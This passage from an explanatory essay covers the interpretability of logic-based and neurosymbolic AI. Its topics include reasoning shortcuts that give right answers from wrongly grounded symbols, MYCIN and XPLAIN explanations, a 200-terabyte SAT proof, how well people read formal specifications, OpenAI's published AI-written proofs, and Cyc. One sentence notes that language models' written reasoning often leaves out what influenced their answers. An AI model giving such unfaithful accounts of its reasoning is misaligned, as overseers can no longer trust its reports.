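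Defenders of logic can also object that Wentworth's definition of interpretability leaves out how a system works. Even with random names, the tree shows that the conclusion depends on k71 having a value below 8, and that changing the 6 to a 9 would remove it. Programmers can recognise a standard calculation in unfamiliar code, and replace it with a better version, without knowing what the data describe. Researchers know from the start which logical rules an inference engine applies. If they discovered that a large neural network worked by applying a list of such rules, they would count it as a major advance even if the rules had no labels.

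Rules also reduce the number of names that need explaining from outside the rules. R1 defines `zth` as anything whose `qxv` is below 8, so anyone who learns that `qxv` means age can work out what `zth` means. A definition can expose a bad name, too. If a rule labels any picture with enough green pixels `tree`, a reader can predict that it will fail in winter, whereas someone with an equivalent neural network would have to discover this by testing.

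For systems that people write by hand, the best reply is that people use the names to decide which data to supply. The engine would calculate the same result whatever the "age" field was called, but clerks type ages into it because of its name. In Wentworth's diagram, the season could come from a calendar and the state of the sprinkler from a sensor on its valve. Replacing the labels with random strings leaves the calculation intact but removes the instructions that people followed to connect it to the world.

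Procedures of this kind can support very large models. The Unity game engine simulates physical objects, Pixar's RenderMan simulates light, and GLEAMviz simulates the worldwide spread of epidemics. Each may be too complicated for any one person to understand completely, but teams maintain and extend them.

Their names can still become inaccurate over time. A hospital might use `prescribed` only for drugs a patient is taking now, until somebody imports old records that include treatments that ended years ago. The rule about Ann would then produce warnings about drugs she no longer takes. Many ordinary software bugs are of this type, and teams catch them by testing rather than by reading variable names. People also wrote these simulators piece by piece, which nobody could do for a billion nodes that a program had inferred from data. A learned model of that size would therefore raise Wentworth's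 problem again, even if it consisted entirely of logic.

A further objection is that interpretability researchers also study how a system uses its concepts. The Dallas experiment was informative because it showed Claude 3.5 Haiku using "Texas" as an intermediate step. But that finding depends on the features labelled "Texas" representing Texas, so studying how a concept is used still requires grounding. The researchers tested the label by swapping in "California" features, so a label in a neural network can have more evidence behind it than a variable name in a handwritten program.

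### Right answers from the wrong symbols

Wentworth's argument shows that a symbol could fail to mean what its name suggests. Experiments with neurosymbolic systems show that this does happen, and that the system may still give correct answers when it does.

Developers of these systems often train the network only on the final answers, such as the sums of handwritten digits, because labelling every intermediate symbol would cost more. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) defines a reasoning shortcut as a case where such a system gives accurate answers that comply with its rules but grounds its symbols incorrectly.

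Suppose the hospital adds a second rule, since doctors also avoid tetracycline in pregnancy:

```
withhold(tetracycline, P) ← young_child(P) ∧ prescribed(P, tetracycline).
withhold(tetracycline, P) ← pregnant(P) ∧ prescribed(P, tetracycline).
```

A network reads the notes of patients who have a prescription and decides whether `young_child` and `pregnant` apply. During training, the developers compare only the final advice with a doctor's. The network happens to learn the two symbols the wrong way round:

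| Patient | Intended symbol | Network's symbol | Advice in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, aged 6 | `young_child` | `pregnant` | withhold |
| Carla, aged 30 and pregnant | `pregnant` | `young_child` | withhold |
| Bob, aged 12 | neither | neither | no reason to withhold |

All the advice is right, so training has no error to correct, and a million more patients like these would not help. The derivation for Ann is valid and faithfully records what the engine did, but it wrongly gives pregnancy as the reason a six-year-old should not have tetracycline.

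The swap is only one of several possible shortcuts. For young children, the network could output `young_child`, `pregnant` or both without changing the advice, and it has the same three options for pregnant adults. This gives 3 × 3 = 9 ways to get every answer right, of which eight are shortcuts. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues found a general formula in 2023, which in its current form is:

```
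number of shortcuts = (number of maps α with β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the data) − 1
```

Here g is the true combination of concepts, α(g) is the combination of symbols the network outputs for it, and β is the answer the rules give. The formula subtracts 1 to exclude the map that gets every symbol right. It counts only shortcuts in which the network always outputs the same symbols for the same situation.

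The standard example is a self-driving car that must stop for red lights and pedestrians. A network can confuse the two and still stop every time it should. One simplified version has three yes-or-no concepts (green light, red light and pedestrian), and the car may go only if the light is green and neither of the others is present. Seven of the eight combinations therefore mean "stop". If all eight occur in training and the network can learn any map, it can map each "stop" combination to any of the seven and still choose the right action. Excluding the correct map, this gives 7⁷ − 1 = 823,542 shortcuts.

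A system that only has to give accurate answers can work well with a shortcut, but the shortcut causes problems when people rely on the symbols. Marconato and colleagues give the example of developers reusing the car's network in an ambulance that may pass red lights in an emergency. If the network represents pedestrians as red lights, the ambulance drives on when there are people in the road. A formal proof that the vehicle always stops for pedestrians would not prevent this, because the proof would apply only to whatever the network labels `pedestrian`.

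The swapped symbols are worse than the clerk's typing error in one respect, because they affect every child and every pregnant patient but give nobody a reason to inspect the tree until the rules change. The wrong age affected one patient, and the wrong advice it produced gave a physician a reason to look.

### How often it happens

A network may not learn a shortcut even when one is possible. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) tested three kinds of neurosymbolic system, DeepProbLog, Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks, in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*. Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks penalise a network during training for breaking the rules.

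One task was to decide whether three binary digits contain an odd number of 1s, and another was to add two handwritten digits. The training data covered every possible combination, and the researchers collected 30 nearly perfect models of each kind. All of the models learned a shortcut on the first task. On the second, 96.7% of the DeepProbLog models, 82.9% of the Semantic Loss models and 100% of the Logic Tensor Networks models did. For example, a network that sees both pictures at once can swap the left and right digits without changing the sum.

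When the researchers made the networks process each digit separately, the figure fell to 0% in every case. This precaution doesn't work for every task. If the task is to tell whether two binary digits differ, a network can read every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 and still answer correctly. With three digits, the same swap would turn every odd count of 1s into an even one.

Separate processing also failed when the training data had gaps. In a harder version of the addition task, the researchers used only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, eight with both digits even and eight with both odd. They also tested DeepProbLog on real driving scenes, with four possible actions and 21 concepts such as whether the road is clear. The table gives F-scores, which run from 0 to 100 and are high only if a system finds most of the cases it should and raises few false alarms.

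| Task | System | Score for answers | Score for symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, 16 pairs | DeepProbLog | 85.1 | 0.1 |
| Addition, 16 pairs | Semantic Loss | 99.3 | 0.2 |
| Addition, 16 pairs | Logic Tensor Networks | 98.1 | 0.3 |
| Driving | DeepProbLog | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| Driving, with labelled symbols in training | DeepProbLog | 68.2 | 60.5 |

In the addition task, the systems gave mostly correct sums while misreading almost every digit. For example, a system might derive 12 from 4 and 8 when the picture showed a 5 and a 7.

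The driving result is less extreme but matters more, because the pictures are real. Shortcuts probably don't account for all the wrong symbols. A comparison system that learned the concepts directly scored only 62.1, and the researchers found that many of the labels relevant to left turns were wrong. Labelling the symbols therefore closed most of the gap that any method could close, but it lowered the accuracy of the answers by about three points.

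These experiments used fairly small networks that had to learn their symbols from the answers. A language model that translates a doctor's note has learned from vast amounts of text how people use the word "age", so it is much less likely to confuse age with pregnancy. Marconato and colleagues expect such training to prevent some shortcuts, but they urge caution because models that process both images and text still misidentify some basic visual concepts. They also cite a 2025 study by Stein and colleagues in which language models invented symbols and programs for a task and reached high accuracy even though the symbols did not match what was in the input. Whether language models have reasoning shortcuts in the strict sense is still an open question.

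### Remedies

If a network has swapped two symbols, swapping their names back fixes the problem only if the network distinguishes the two concepts. If it outputs `pregnant` for every patient who should not have tetracycline, renaming that symbol will not distinguish Ann from Carla.

Adding another task can force the network to distinguish `young_child` from `pregnant`. For example, the hospital could also train it to predict which patients belong on the children's ward, which depends on `young_child` but not on `pregnant`. Marconato and colleagues tested a similar approach with handwritten digits. Systems that learned only to add three pairs of digits scored 0 for their symbols, while systems that learned to both add and multiply the same pairs scored between 98.3 and 99.8. However, developers have to find a suitable second task, and some combinations of tasks still allow shortcuts.

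Labelling the symbols is more direct, but in the worst case, ruling out every shortcut requires examples of every combination of concepts. The 21 concepts in the driving task have about two million combinations. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) proposes labelling only a few examples of each concept. The system averages the network's internal representations of these examples into a prototype, then classifies new inputs by how close they are to each prototype. In theory, this removes as many shortcuts as full labelling does, provided that the examples of each concept form a separate cluster. That condition is plausible for handwritten digits but harder to guarantee for images of busy streets.

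Before training, developers can also check whether a set of rules allows only one reading of its symbols, using a method from *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026). One necessary condition is that swapping any two values changes the answers. The two tetracycline rules fail this test, so the hospital would know that it needed labels or another task.

Reasoning shortcuts also depend on how the rules are built into training. In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, Takemura and Inoue (2026) encode rules and constraints together in a single matrix, and report that such design choices are critical to reducing shortcuts. However, no design can recover a distinction that is missing from both the rules and the data.

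When a shortcut can't be removed, the system can still warn people about it. A method called BEARS trains a group of networks, typically five to ten, and encourages them to learn different shortcuts. If half the networks label Ann `young_child` and half label her `pregnant`, their average gives each symbol a probability of 50%, although they all agree that she should not have the drug. A nurse would then know that she could use the advice but not the explanation. According to Marconato and colleagues, a 2026 method called NeSyDM produces warnings at least as good with a single network.

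None of the remedies in their survey has eliminated shortcuts from the driving task, and researchers have not yet tried several of them on it. The most reliable remedies need people to provide labels or extra tasks, which loses part of the advantage of training on answers alone.

### Which parts of Ann's tree survive

The structure of Ann's derivation does not depend on its names. Even in the version with random strings, the conclusion follows from the premises, the tree records which premises the engine used, and a reader can work out which changes would block the conclusion. R1 defines `young_child` in terms of `age`, so as long as `age` means age, the name `young_child` needs no separate evidence. Readers just have to remember that it means only "under eight" here.

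Whether the symbol `age` means age depends on how the fact got into the knowledge base. If a clerk typed it into a field with that name, or a language model copied it from a note the nurse can see, the nurse can compare it with Ann's records. If a network learned the symbol only by being trained to give correct advice about tetracycline, the accuracy of its advice is no evidence that the symbol means age. Someone has to test the symbol on patients whose ages they already know.

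## Whether a correct derivation explains the conclusion to a person

Suppose that `age` does mean age, that Ann really is six, and that every step of her derivation is valid. A nurse reads the tree and asks why a six-year-old should not have tetracycline. The only answer in the tree is R2, the rule that young children should not have it.

### The reason MYCIN did not have

The drug builds up in developing bones and can permanently blacken a child's teeth. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article by Clancey, fills in the steps between the two halves of MYCIN's rule:

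```
tetracycline in a young patient
  → the drug binds in growing bones (chelation)
  → the teeth discolour
  → an undesirable change to the body
  → do not give tetracycline
```

MYCIN's WHY and HOW commands could display the rule but none of these steps, because nobody had written them down. The steps are the same for every patient, so the program could prescribe correctly without them. When Clancey's group asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, the physicians very often could not explain why the rules were correct.

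Clancey found this problem when he tried to teach medical students with MYCIN's rules, using a program called GUIDON. A student who has memorised the rule can apply it, but one who knows that the drug can stain teeth also knows when to break it. If Ann had an infection that might kill her, a doctor might prescribe the drug despite the risk of stained teeth, but nothing in R2 suggests this exception.

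Clancey distinguished a rule's justification, which explains why the rule is correct, from strategy, which determines which rules and questions come first. One MYCIN rule applies to patients who are over 17 and alcoholic. The order of those two conditions makes no logical difference, but MYCIN checked them in the order written, so it never used this rule to ask whether a small child was an alcoholic. The rule's author had a good reason for putting age first, but the rule did not record it. MYCIN tried the rules about types of meningitis merely in the order its developers had entered them, so a student who asked why it considered one type before another could learn nothing about medicine from the answer.

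Clancey and a colleague later rebuilt the rules as a new system, NEOMYCIN, which stated its strategies separately. One was to consider common causes of a disease before unusual ones. To apply this strategy, the system also needed what Clancey called structural knowledge, such as which causes of meningitis are unusual. Working out what the old rules were for took many hours of consultation with their original authors.

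A justification can be expanded indefinitely. Each arrow in the tetracycline chain stands for smaller steps, and a few levels down those steps involve chemical bonding. Clancey argued that an explanation can stop once it reaches something the listener already understands. Most people are satisfied to hear that the drug discolours teeth and do not ask why that is undesirable. So the same derivation can explain a conclusion to a pharmacist but not to a parent, if it stops at something only the pharmacist understands.

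A satisfying explanation may still be false. Medical students used to learn that bacteria eat glucose, which helped them remember that low glucose in the fluid around the brain and spine suggests bacterial meningitis. Biologists have since discredited this explanation, but it still works as a memory aid. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) came to see a justification as a record that helps later readers work out why somebody wrote a rule and improve it, rather than as proof that the rule is correct.

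### Building a program from its reasons

A developer could fix this by attaching a paragraph about teeth to R2. Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, objected that the developer can then change the rule without updating the paragraph, so the explanation may no longer match what the program does. The developer also has to anticipate every question.

Swartout instead had a computer write the program from the underlying medical facts and record how it did so. He tested this on a program that gave advice about digitalis, a heart drug whose toxic dose is not much higher than its useful one. An earlier version produced explanations by translating its code into English. The explanations showed that the program had set a "factor of reduction" for high calcium to 0.75, but not why high calcium called for a lower dose. They also covered the program's own record-keeping, which was of no interest to a doctor.

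XPLAIN started with two collections of knowledge. The domain model held facts about causes, and the domain principles described what to do about them. In simplified form:

```
Domain model
  high calcium    ─┐
  low potassium   ─┼─► more automaticity ─► ventricular fibrillation
  more digitalis  ─┘

Domain principle
  If a finding and a drug contribute to the same dangerous change,
  give less of the drug to patients who have the finding.
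```

Automaticity is the tendency of other parts of the heart to take over from its natural pacemaker, and ventricular fibrillation is a dangerous disturbance of the heart's rhythm. XPLAIN searched the model for findings that fitted the principle, found high calcium and low potassium, and wrote a rule for each. When a doctor asked why the adviser needed the patient's potassium level, XPLAIN could use its record to answer that low potassium and digitalis both increase automaticity, which may lead to fibrillation.

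A hospital could handle tetracycline the same way. The domain model would include the fact that tetracycline discolours growing teeth, and a principle would advise against drugs that cause lasting, undesirable changes. R2 would then be a conclusion, and the nurse could ask for its derivation. She could not find out why the drug binds in growing bones unless somebody had added that too.

Writing down the reasons also exposed a medical mistake. The old adviser treated myxedema, a disease caused by an underactive thyroid, as a condition that makes patients more sensitive to digitalis. The new principle covered only conditions whose effects add to those of the drug, and the effects of myxedema do not. Swartout went back to the medical literature and found that myxedema slows the removal of digitalis through the kidneys, so it belonged in the part of the program that estimates how much of the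 drug is still in the body.

Swartout rebuilt only major parts of the adviser, and its explanations had gaps. XPLAIN could not explain why it treated two effects as additive, although that is a medical question. It also could not indicate how much its advice mattered. If it recommended at 11 p.m. giving the next dose in three hours, a doctor might wake the patient at 2 a.m., even though a few hours either way make little difference.

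### A proof of 200 terabytes

A complete mathematical proof contains every step, but it can have far too many steps for anyone to read. The best-known example is about Pythagorean triples, which are whole numbers such as 3, 4 and 5 for which a² + b² = c². The problem is whether we can colour every whole number red or blue so that no triple has all three numbers in the same colour.

In *Solving and Verifying the Boolean Pythagorean Triples Problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016) proved that the numbers from 1 to 7,824 can be coloured red or blue so that no three numbers satisfying a² + b² = c² are all the same colour, but that the numbers from 1 to 7,825 cannot. The first half is easy to check, because a computer can test a given colouring in a second. For the second half, they had to rule out all 2⁷⁸²⁵ possible colourings, a number with more than 2,300 digits.

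They first translated the problem into logic. Let x₃ be true if 3 is red and false if it is blue. Each triple then gives two conditions:

```
x₃ ∨ x₄ ∨ x₅            at least one of 3, 4 and 5 is red
¬x₃ ∨ ¬x₄ ∨ ¬x₅         at least one of 3, 4 and 5 is blue
```

The symbol ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". If 3 and 4 are both red, 5 has to be blue. If 12 is also blue, 13 has to be red, because 5, 12 and 13 also form a triple. A program called a SAT solver follows such consequences until it finds a colouring or a contradiction. Heule and colleagues split the problem into a million cases, and the solver found a contradiction in every one in about two days on 800 processor cores.

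The solver also wrote a proof listing each condition it added or deleted. A checker confirms that no addition could have turned a solvable problem into an unsolvable one. For most additions, the checker assumes the new condition is false, follows the consequences and looks for a contradiction. The list ends with a condition that nothing can satisfy, so the original problem has no solution. The checker must also confirm that the million cases cover every possibility.

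The whole proof takes up almost 200 terabytes. If each byte were one character, a person reading 1,000 characters a minute without a break would need about 380,000 years. Heule and colleagues published a 68-gigabyte compressed file from which anyone can reconstruct the proof. Reconstructing it takes about 13,000 hours of processor time, and checking it takes another 16,000.

A reader has to trust the checker and the translation into logic, but not the solver. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes a formally verified checker that confirmed all million cases again, which leaves less doubt about the checking. The run used 2,608 days of computing time and a more detailed version of the proof that filled 389 terabytes. The result still depends on the translation being right, but the program that wrote the conditions has only 19 lines, so a person can read it.

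Heule and colleagues describe proofs of this kind as "a giant heap of random information" from a human point of view. But they also offer a much shorter account of why 7,825 is the limit. In every successful colouring of the numbers up to 7,824, they found that 5,180 and 5,865 have one colour, while 625 and 7,800 have the other. Both pairs form a triple with 7,825:

```
5180² + 5865² = 7825²
 625² + 7800² = 7825²
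```

If 7,825 is red, it completes a red triple, and if it is blue, it completes a blue one. Anyone can follow this argument, and it explains more than the 200 terabytes do. However, a computer also produced its main premise, that every successful colouring agrees on those four numbers. A reader can understand the last step and still not know why the colours must be that way. Heule and colleagues did not know whether a readable proof exists or whether an enormous list of cases is the best possible.

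### How well people read logic

Ann's four statements are short enough to read, and a hospital would expect its staff to notice if one were wrong. Advocates of explicit rules depend on people noticing such errors, because soundness lets people concentrate on the premises, which helps only if they are good at judging them.

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested this with 62 adults, of whom 13 rated themselves as familiar with formal methods (the use of logic to specify and verify systems). The participants saw a simple game of capture the flag on a grid, together with a logical specification for the blue team's movements. A specification in this style might be:

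```
G[0,20] ¬near_red  ∧  F[0,15] at_flag
```

G means "at every moment" and F means "at some moment", so blue must stay away from the red players from time 0 to 20 and reach the flag by time 15. Participants had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the specification would win the game, no plan could obey it, or some plan could obey it and still fail to win. The last answer is correct here, because blue also has to bring the flag home and the formula doesn't require that.

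Each participant judged 30 specifications. The average score was 13.6, or 45%. Half of the specifications in the experiment were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

People were too ready to approve specifications. Their judgments were mostly correct for valid specifications but mostly wrong for those that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that many participants stopped looking once they found one winning plan. A pharmacist could make the same mistake with R1 by checking that it protects Ann without looking for a child it fails to protect.

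Participants who were more familiar with formal methods tended to score higher, but the correlation was weak (0.28, where 1 is a perfect relationship). Those who rated themselves as familiar were equally confident whether they were right or wrong.

Symbolic notation does not easily explain the errors, because some of the specifications appeared as indented English text and others as decision trees. Participants preferred the English, but neither format significantly affected their accuracy. More complicated specifications did not produce significantly more errors either, perhaps because even the longest had only 49 symbols.

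The participants were new to the game, and their task was harder than reading a finished derivation. They had to consider every plan that a set of rules allowed, whereas a nurse with Ann's tree follows one argument about one patient. Siu and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment by Greenman and others, in which students and researchers trained in a similar logic judged whether a single sequence of events obeyed a formula. The students and researchers were more accurate, though they too had more trouble recognising a mismatch than a match. People may therefore be able to follow why a program withheld a drug from Ann but not to tell whether its rules are safe for everyone.

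Other studies that Siu and colleagues review suggest that people recognise logical notation more easily than they interpret it. Students taking a course on formal specification identified symbols correctly 89% of the time, but interpreted logical implications correctly 79% of the time and incomplete operations 63% of the time. In another study, trained computer scientists fell back on everyday habits of reasoning, especially when the formulas referred to familiar things. Although names such as `young_child` may make a rule easier to read, they may therefore also make readers more likely to miss a mistake in it.

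Researchers have rarely checked any of this. Siu and colleagues, whose own formulas are in a temporal logic, found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 in which researchers claimed that people could interpret temporal logic specifications. None of those researchers had tested the claim on anyone but themselves.

The way a set of rules is organised also affects how well people can use it. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, gave people rules for recommending meals or medicines to aliens, so that nobody could rely on what they already knew. Participants had to predict a recommendation, check a given one, or say whether it would still be right if one fact about the alien changed. The researchers varied the length of the rules, how often conditions were repeated, and how many new concepts the rules defined. New concepts affected performance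 more than repeated conditions did, for both meals and medicines and in all three tasks.

R1 defines a new concept of this kind, `young_child`. The name makes R2 shorter but gives the reader one more definition to remember. A hospital with two rules could leave out the name and write "under eight" in R2. With fifty rules about young children, the name would avoid a lot of repetition, and developers would have to test which version their readers understand better.

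### Proofs written by neural networks

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts that an unreleased model had written. They belong to 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation with about 4,000 problems. Many of the proofs also exist in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker.

A very small theorem about Ann's age would look like this in Lean:

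```
theorem ann_under_eight (age : Nat) (h : age = 6) : age < 8 := by omega
```

The part before `:=` is the theorem. It states that if `age` is a whole number and equals 6, then it is less than 8. The word `omega` runs a program that searches for a proof in whole-number arithmetic, and Lean checks the proof it finds. The reader learns that the theorem is true without seeing the steps. Anyone can supply them here, but in a research proof the line that leaves them out may be the one a mathematician most wants to understand.

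The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised fourteen others. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean version. For these results, readers can leave the individual steps to the checker if the formal theorem matches the manuscript's claim, but they still have to judge whether the result is new and whether it matters. Mathematicians have to find any errors in the rest by reading.

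Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026) points out that checking a proof and understanding the ideas behind it are separate tasks. An independent group of mathematicians that advised OpenAI on the release did not endorse the proofs, but it asked AI companies to publish formal proofs where possible and called for funding to help researchers understand the results.

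A checked proof also doesn't record how the model found it. The model may have tried many approaches that failed, or adapted an argument from a paper in its training data. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI released summaries of the model's reasoning for only 10 of the 372 families. Even these summaries may not be faithful, since the written reasoning of language models often leaves out what influenced their answers.

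Human mathematicians also leave out their failed attempts, which doesn't make their theorems less true, but readers can ask a colleague where an idea came from. The history of attempts also matters for judging claims about the model. OpenAI has said that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, but it did not publish the prompts. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland advises treating such claims as unverified until other people can use the model and repeat the results. Lean cannot verify them, because it would accept the same proof whether the model found it in one attempt or a thousand.

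### Shorter explanations and the errors they add

The usual remedy for a long derivation is to summarise it. Swartout's system, for example, left out record-keeping steps when it answered a doctor. A summary becomes risky when it drops something the reader could have corrected. "Ann is too young for tetracycline" is shorter than the full derivation, but a nurse who reads it won't notice that a clerk typed her age as 6 instead of 16. A sound engine guarantees that the inferences are valid but not that the premises are true, so a summary should cut the inferences first and keep the facts about the patient.

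Swartout also considered what he called "white lies", explanations that are simpler than the truth. One version of the digitalis adviser reduced the dose by a fixed percentage whenever potassium fell below a threshold, while a later version reduced it gradually as potassium fell. The threshold is easier to explain, so a doctor could learn about it first. But a doctor who heard only the simple version would expect too large a reduction for a patient whose potassium was slightly low. A program that uses white lies therefore has to explain afterwards how it really works.

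Lage and colleagues cite a study of programs that advise clinicians. Very detailed explanations increased people's trust in the programs but also made them rely on the programs too much. Short explanations, or none, prevented this overreliance but reduced trust.

People often want to know why one thing happened and not another. A nurse might ask why Ann cannot have tetracycline when Bob can. The program can compare their trees and report that Ann is six, Bob is twelve, and the minimum age is eight. This answer is much shorter than two complete derivations, and it contains the facts that made the difference.

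But a program can easily get such an answer wrong if it looks at only one derivation. Suppose Ann is also allergic to tetracycline, and another rule withholds the drug from allergic patients. Judging only by the tree based on her age, the program would conclude that she could have the drug if she were eight, but the allergy rule would still apply. To answer correctly, the program has to change her age, run the engine again and check whether the conclusion still follows. Even a correct answer describes only the rules, since the drug doesn't suddenly become safe for a child's teeth on her eighth birthday.

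A language model can turn a derivation into plain English for a nurse, a parent or a pharmacist. It might tell Ann's mother that the program withheld the drug because it stains growing teeth. That is true of the drug and probably the most helpful thing to tell her, but the program has no rule about teeth. If the hospital later used the same program for a related drug that did not stain teeth, she would wrongly expect it to take the difference into account. Swartout found the same fault in handwritten explanations, which can also disagree with the program. Developers can avoid it by using fixed templates, as Moxia does, or by marking which sentences come from the derivation and which the language model added.

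Better English may not be enough, because it did not significantly improve accuracy in the capture-the-flag experiment. Siu and colleagues suggest showing people examples of what a specification allows, or asking them to choose the valid one from several. They also suggest training people to look for cases that break the rules, as auditors do. For the tetracycline rule, the program could print its advice for patients aged seven, eight and nine next to R1, which would expose a mistranslation such as "A ≤ 8".

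## How much knowledge can be written in logic, and at what cost

A pharmacist can check R1 by looking at the program's advice for three patients. A program that reasons about everyday life would need millions of rules, which people would have to write, correct and update. It would also have to search them fast enough to be useful, which gets harder as the logical language becomes more expressive.

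### What a logic can leave open

Levesque and Brachman (1985), in *A Fundamental Tradeoff in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, argued that no reasoning program can avoid this trade-off. They also explained that people want an expressive language mainly to record incomplete knowledge.

First-order logic can express some facts that an ordinary database can't, because it has "or" and "there is". A database can record that Ann has a prescription for tetracycline, but not that she has one for either tetracycline or penicillin, or that some unidentified person on her ward is allergic to penicillin.

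A program with incomplete knowledge has to reason by cases. In one of Levesque and Brachman's examples, a university database lists two computer science courses, csc248 and csc373. If the list is complete, a program can find the number of courses by counting them. Now suppose that csc148 or csc149, or both, are also computer science courses, and that csc373 is the only computer science course with an odd number. The answer is now three, because csc149 has an odd number and is ruled out, so csc148 must be a computer science course. To find this answer, the program has to consider both courses and reject one.

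There are more than a billion ways to choose one option from each of thirty unrelated statements of the form "A or B". Good programs skip most of these combinations, but every known method needs exponential time on some problems.

| Logic | Example of what it can express | Cost of deciding whether a conclusion follows |
|---|---|---|
| Propositional logic | "Ann takes tetracycline or penicillin", with separate statements for each patient | Always possible, but can take exponential time |
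| Datalog | R2, which covers every patient at once, but no conclusions with "or" | For a fixed set of rules, time grows polynomially with the number of facts |
| Description logics | "A patient whose every drug is an antibiotic", as a definition | Ranges from polynomial to exponential or worse, depending on the language |
| First-order logic | "Some doctor has treated every patient on the ward" | Undecidable |
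| Higher-order logic | "Ann and her twin have every property in common" | Undecidable, and no procedure can find all the valid conclusions |

"Undecidable" means that no program can stop with the right answer to every possible question, however much time and memory it has. A complete procedure will eventually find a proof of any first-order conclusion that follows from the premises, but it may run forever on one that doesn't. Someone who has waited a week for an answer therefore can't tell whether the procedure needs more time or no proof exists.

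Rules like Ann's can also become undecidable if they contain functions that create new terms. With a function for "the mother of", a program can refer to Ann's mother, her mother's mother, and so on without end. Datalog leaves such functions out, so it can derive only a finite number of facts from a given knowledge base, and forward chaining always stops.

These are worst cases, and a program may answer most real questions quickly. Levesque and Brachman accept that a mathematician with an open problem can wait months for a theorem prover to finish. But a robot that needs to know whether it is raining can't wait that long, and neither can a nurse with a patient.

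Adding a single feature to a language can make reasoning in it much slower. Levesque and Brachman compared two small languages for describing types of people. Both could describe a person whose every friend is a doctor, but only one could describe a person whose every *male* friend is a doctor. Without this extra feature, the time needed to decide whether everyone who fits one description must also fit another grows with the square of the descriptions' length, so descriptions ten times as long take about a hundred times as long. Levesque and Brachman translated logical formulas into descriptions that use the feature, which proved that any fast method for comparing such descriptions would also be a fast method for deciding what follows in propositional logic. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

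One response is to use only languages that guarantee a quick answer. Doyle and Patil objected in 1991 that such restrictions rule out too many of the definitions people need, and that worst-case time is a poor measure of a system's usefulness. For example, a fast language is no use to a hospital if it can't express the hospital's guideline.

Another response is to keep the expressive language and stop the engine after a fixed time. Levesque and Brachman call this a pseudo-solution, because nobody can specify in advance which questions the system will answer. The time limit also makes a negative answer harder to interpret. If the program can't derive that it should withhold tetracycline from Ann, the reason may be a missing fact or a search that stopped too early. An engine like s(CASP) can justify a "no" only if it finishes the search.

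### Cyc's 1,100 reasoning programs

Cyc's developers chose expressiveness. They began in the 1980s with simple records of objects and their attributes, but found that these could not represent much of what people say. Take "Every Swede has a king" and "Every Swede has a mother", which have the same grammar but a different logical form:

```
∃k ∀s  king(k, s)       there is one k who is king of every Swede s
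∀s ∃m  mother(m, s)     for every Swede s, there is a mother m
```

By the end of that decade, they were using CycL, a higher-order language that also allows statements about other statements.

To decide what to put in the Cyc knowledge base, its builders read random pieces of text and looked for things the writer had assumed every reader would know. For example, if a text says that somebody led a horse into a barn "while its head was still wet", readers know that the head belongs to the horse because barns don't have heads, but writers rarely state this. Lenat (1995) gives other examples, such as that people have to be awake to eat, and that half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter but half a table is not a table.

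Liu's *Cyc*, an outside account, puts the total at 30 million statements. At 2,000 working hours a year, the project's own figure of 2,000 person-years allows about eight minutes per statement. Yet Lenat once estimated that one rule took about 80 minutes to write and test. Most of the statements must therefore be much simpler than a typical rule, or the developers must have added many of them in bulk. Bulk addition would be hard to reconcile with the claim that people checked each statement by hand.

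Lenat and Marcus report that larger teams generally produced less in total than smaller ones, because their work was less coherent and they had more layers of management.

However, one general rule can replace a huge number of specific facts. A list of pairs that let Cyc look up whether Bullwinkle the Moose is Mickey Mouse, and so on for every other such pair, would have more than 10²⁰ entries. Rules such as "no moose is a mouse" would reduce this to about a hundred million for the 10,000 most common types of living thing. The developers instead gave Cyc the standard biological classification and a single default rule that two groups share no members unless one is part of the other.

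Speed was the main difficulty because Cyc held so many statements in such an expressive language. A general theorem prover can in principle work on anything written in CycL, but Lenat and Marcus describe it as very, very slow. Cyc therefore stores many statements in several forms, each suited to a specialised reasoning program. It had 20 of these programs in 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023.

One of Cyc's specialised programs solves quadratic equations with the usual formula, and another balances chemical equations. A more general one handles chains of locations. To decide whether Austin is in the Milky Way, a theorem prover might have to follow dozens of links, from the city to the state, the country and so on. The specialised program works out all such chains in advance and looks up the answer in one step. For each question, Cyc uses the most efficient program that can make progress, and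 repeats this until it has an answer or runs out of time.

Cyc used its general theorem prover only as a last resort. Lenat reports in a footnote that more than a million queries in a row had reached the prover and timed out, and that the team had quietly switched it off about ten years earlier, with no effect except that Cyc sometimes ran a little faster.

This weakens the promise of a single, uniform derivation. The soundness proof for Ann's four statements covers an engine with one rule of inference, whereas each of Cyc's programs needs its own evidence that it is correct. The stored copies of Cyc's knowledge must also agree. If a hospital moves a ward to another building and a developer corrects only the statement of the ward's location, Cyc will still give the old answer as long as the table of locations contains the old chains. Cycorp, the company that owns Cyc, employs a system architect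 whose responsibilities include the mechanism for keeping such conclusions up to date.

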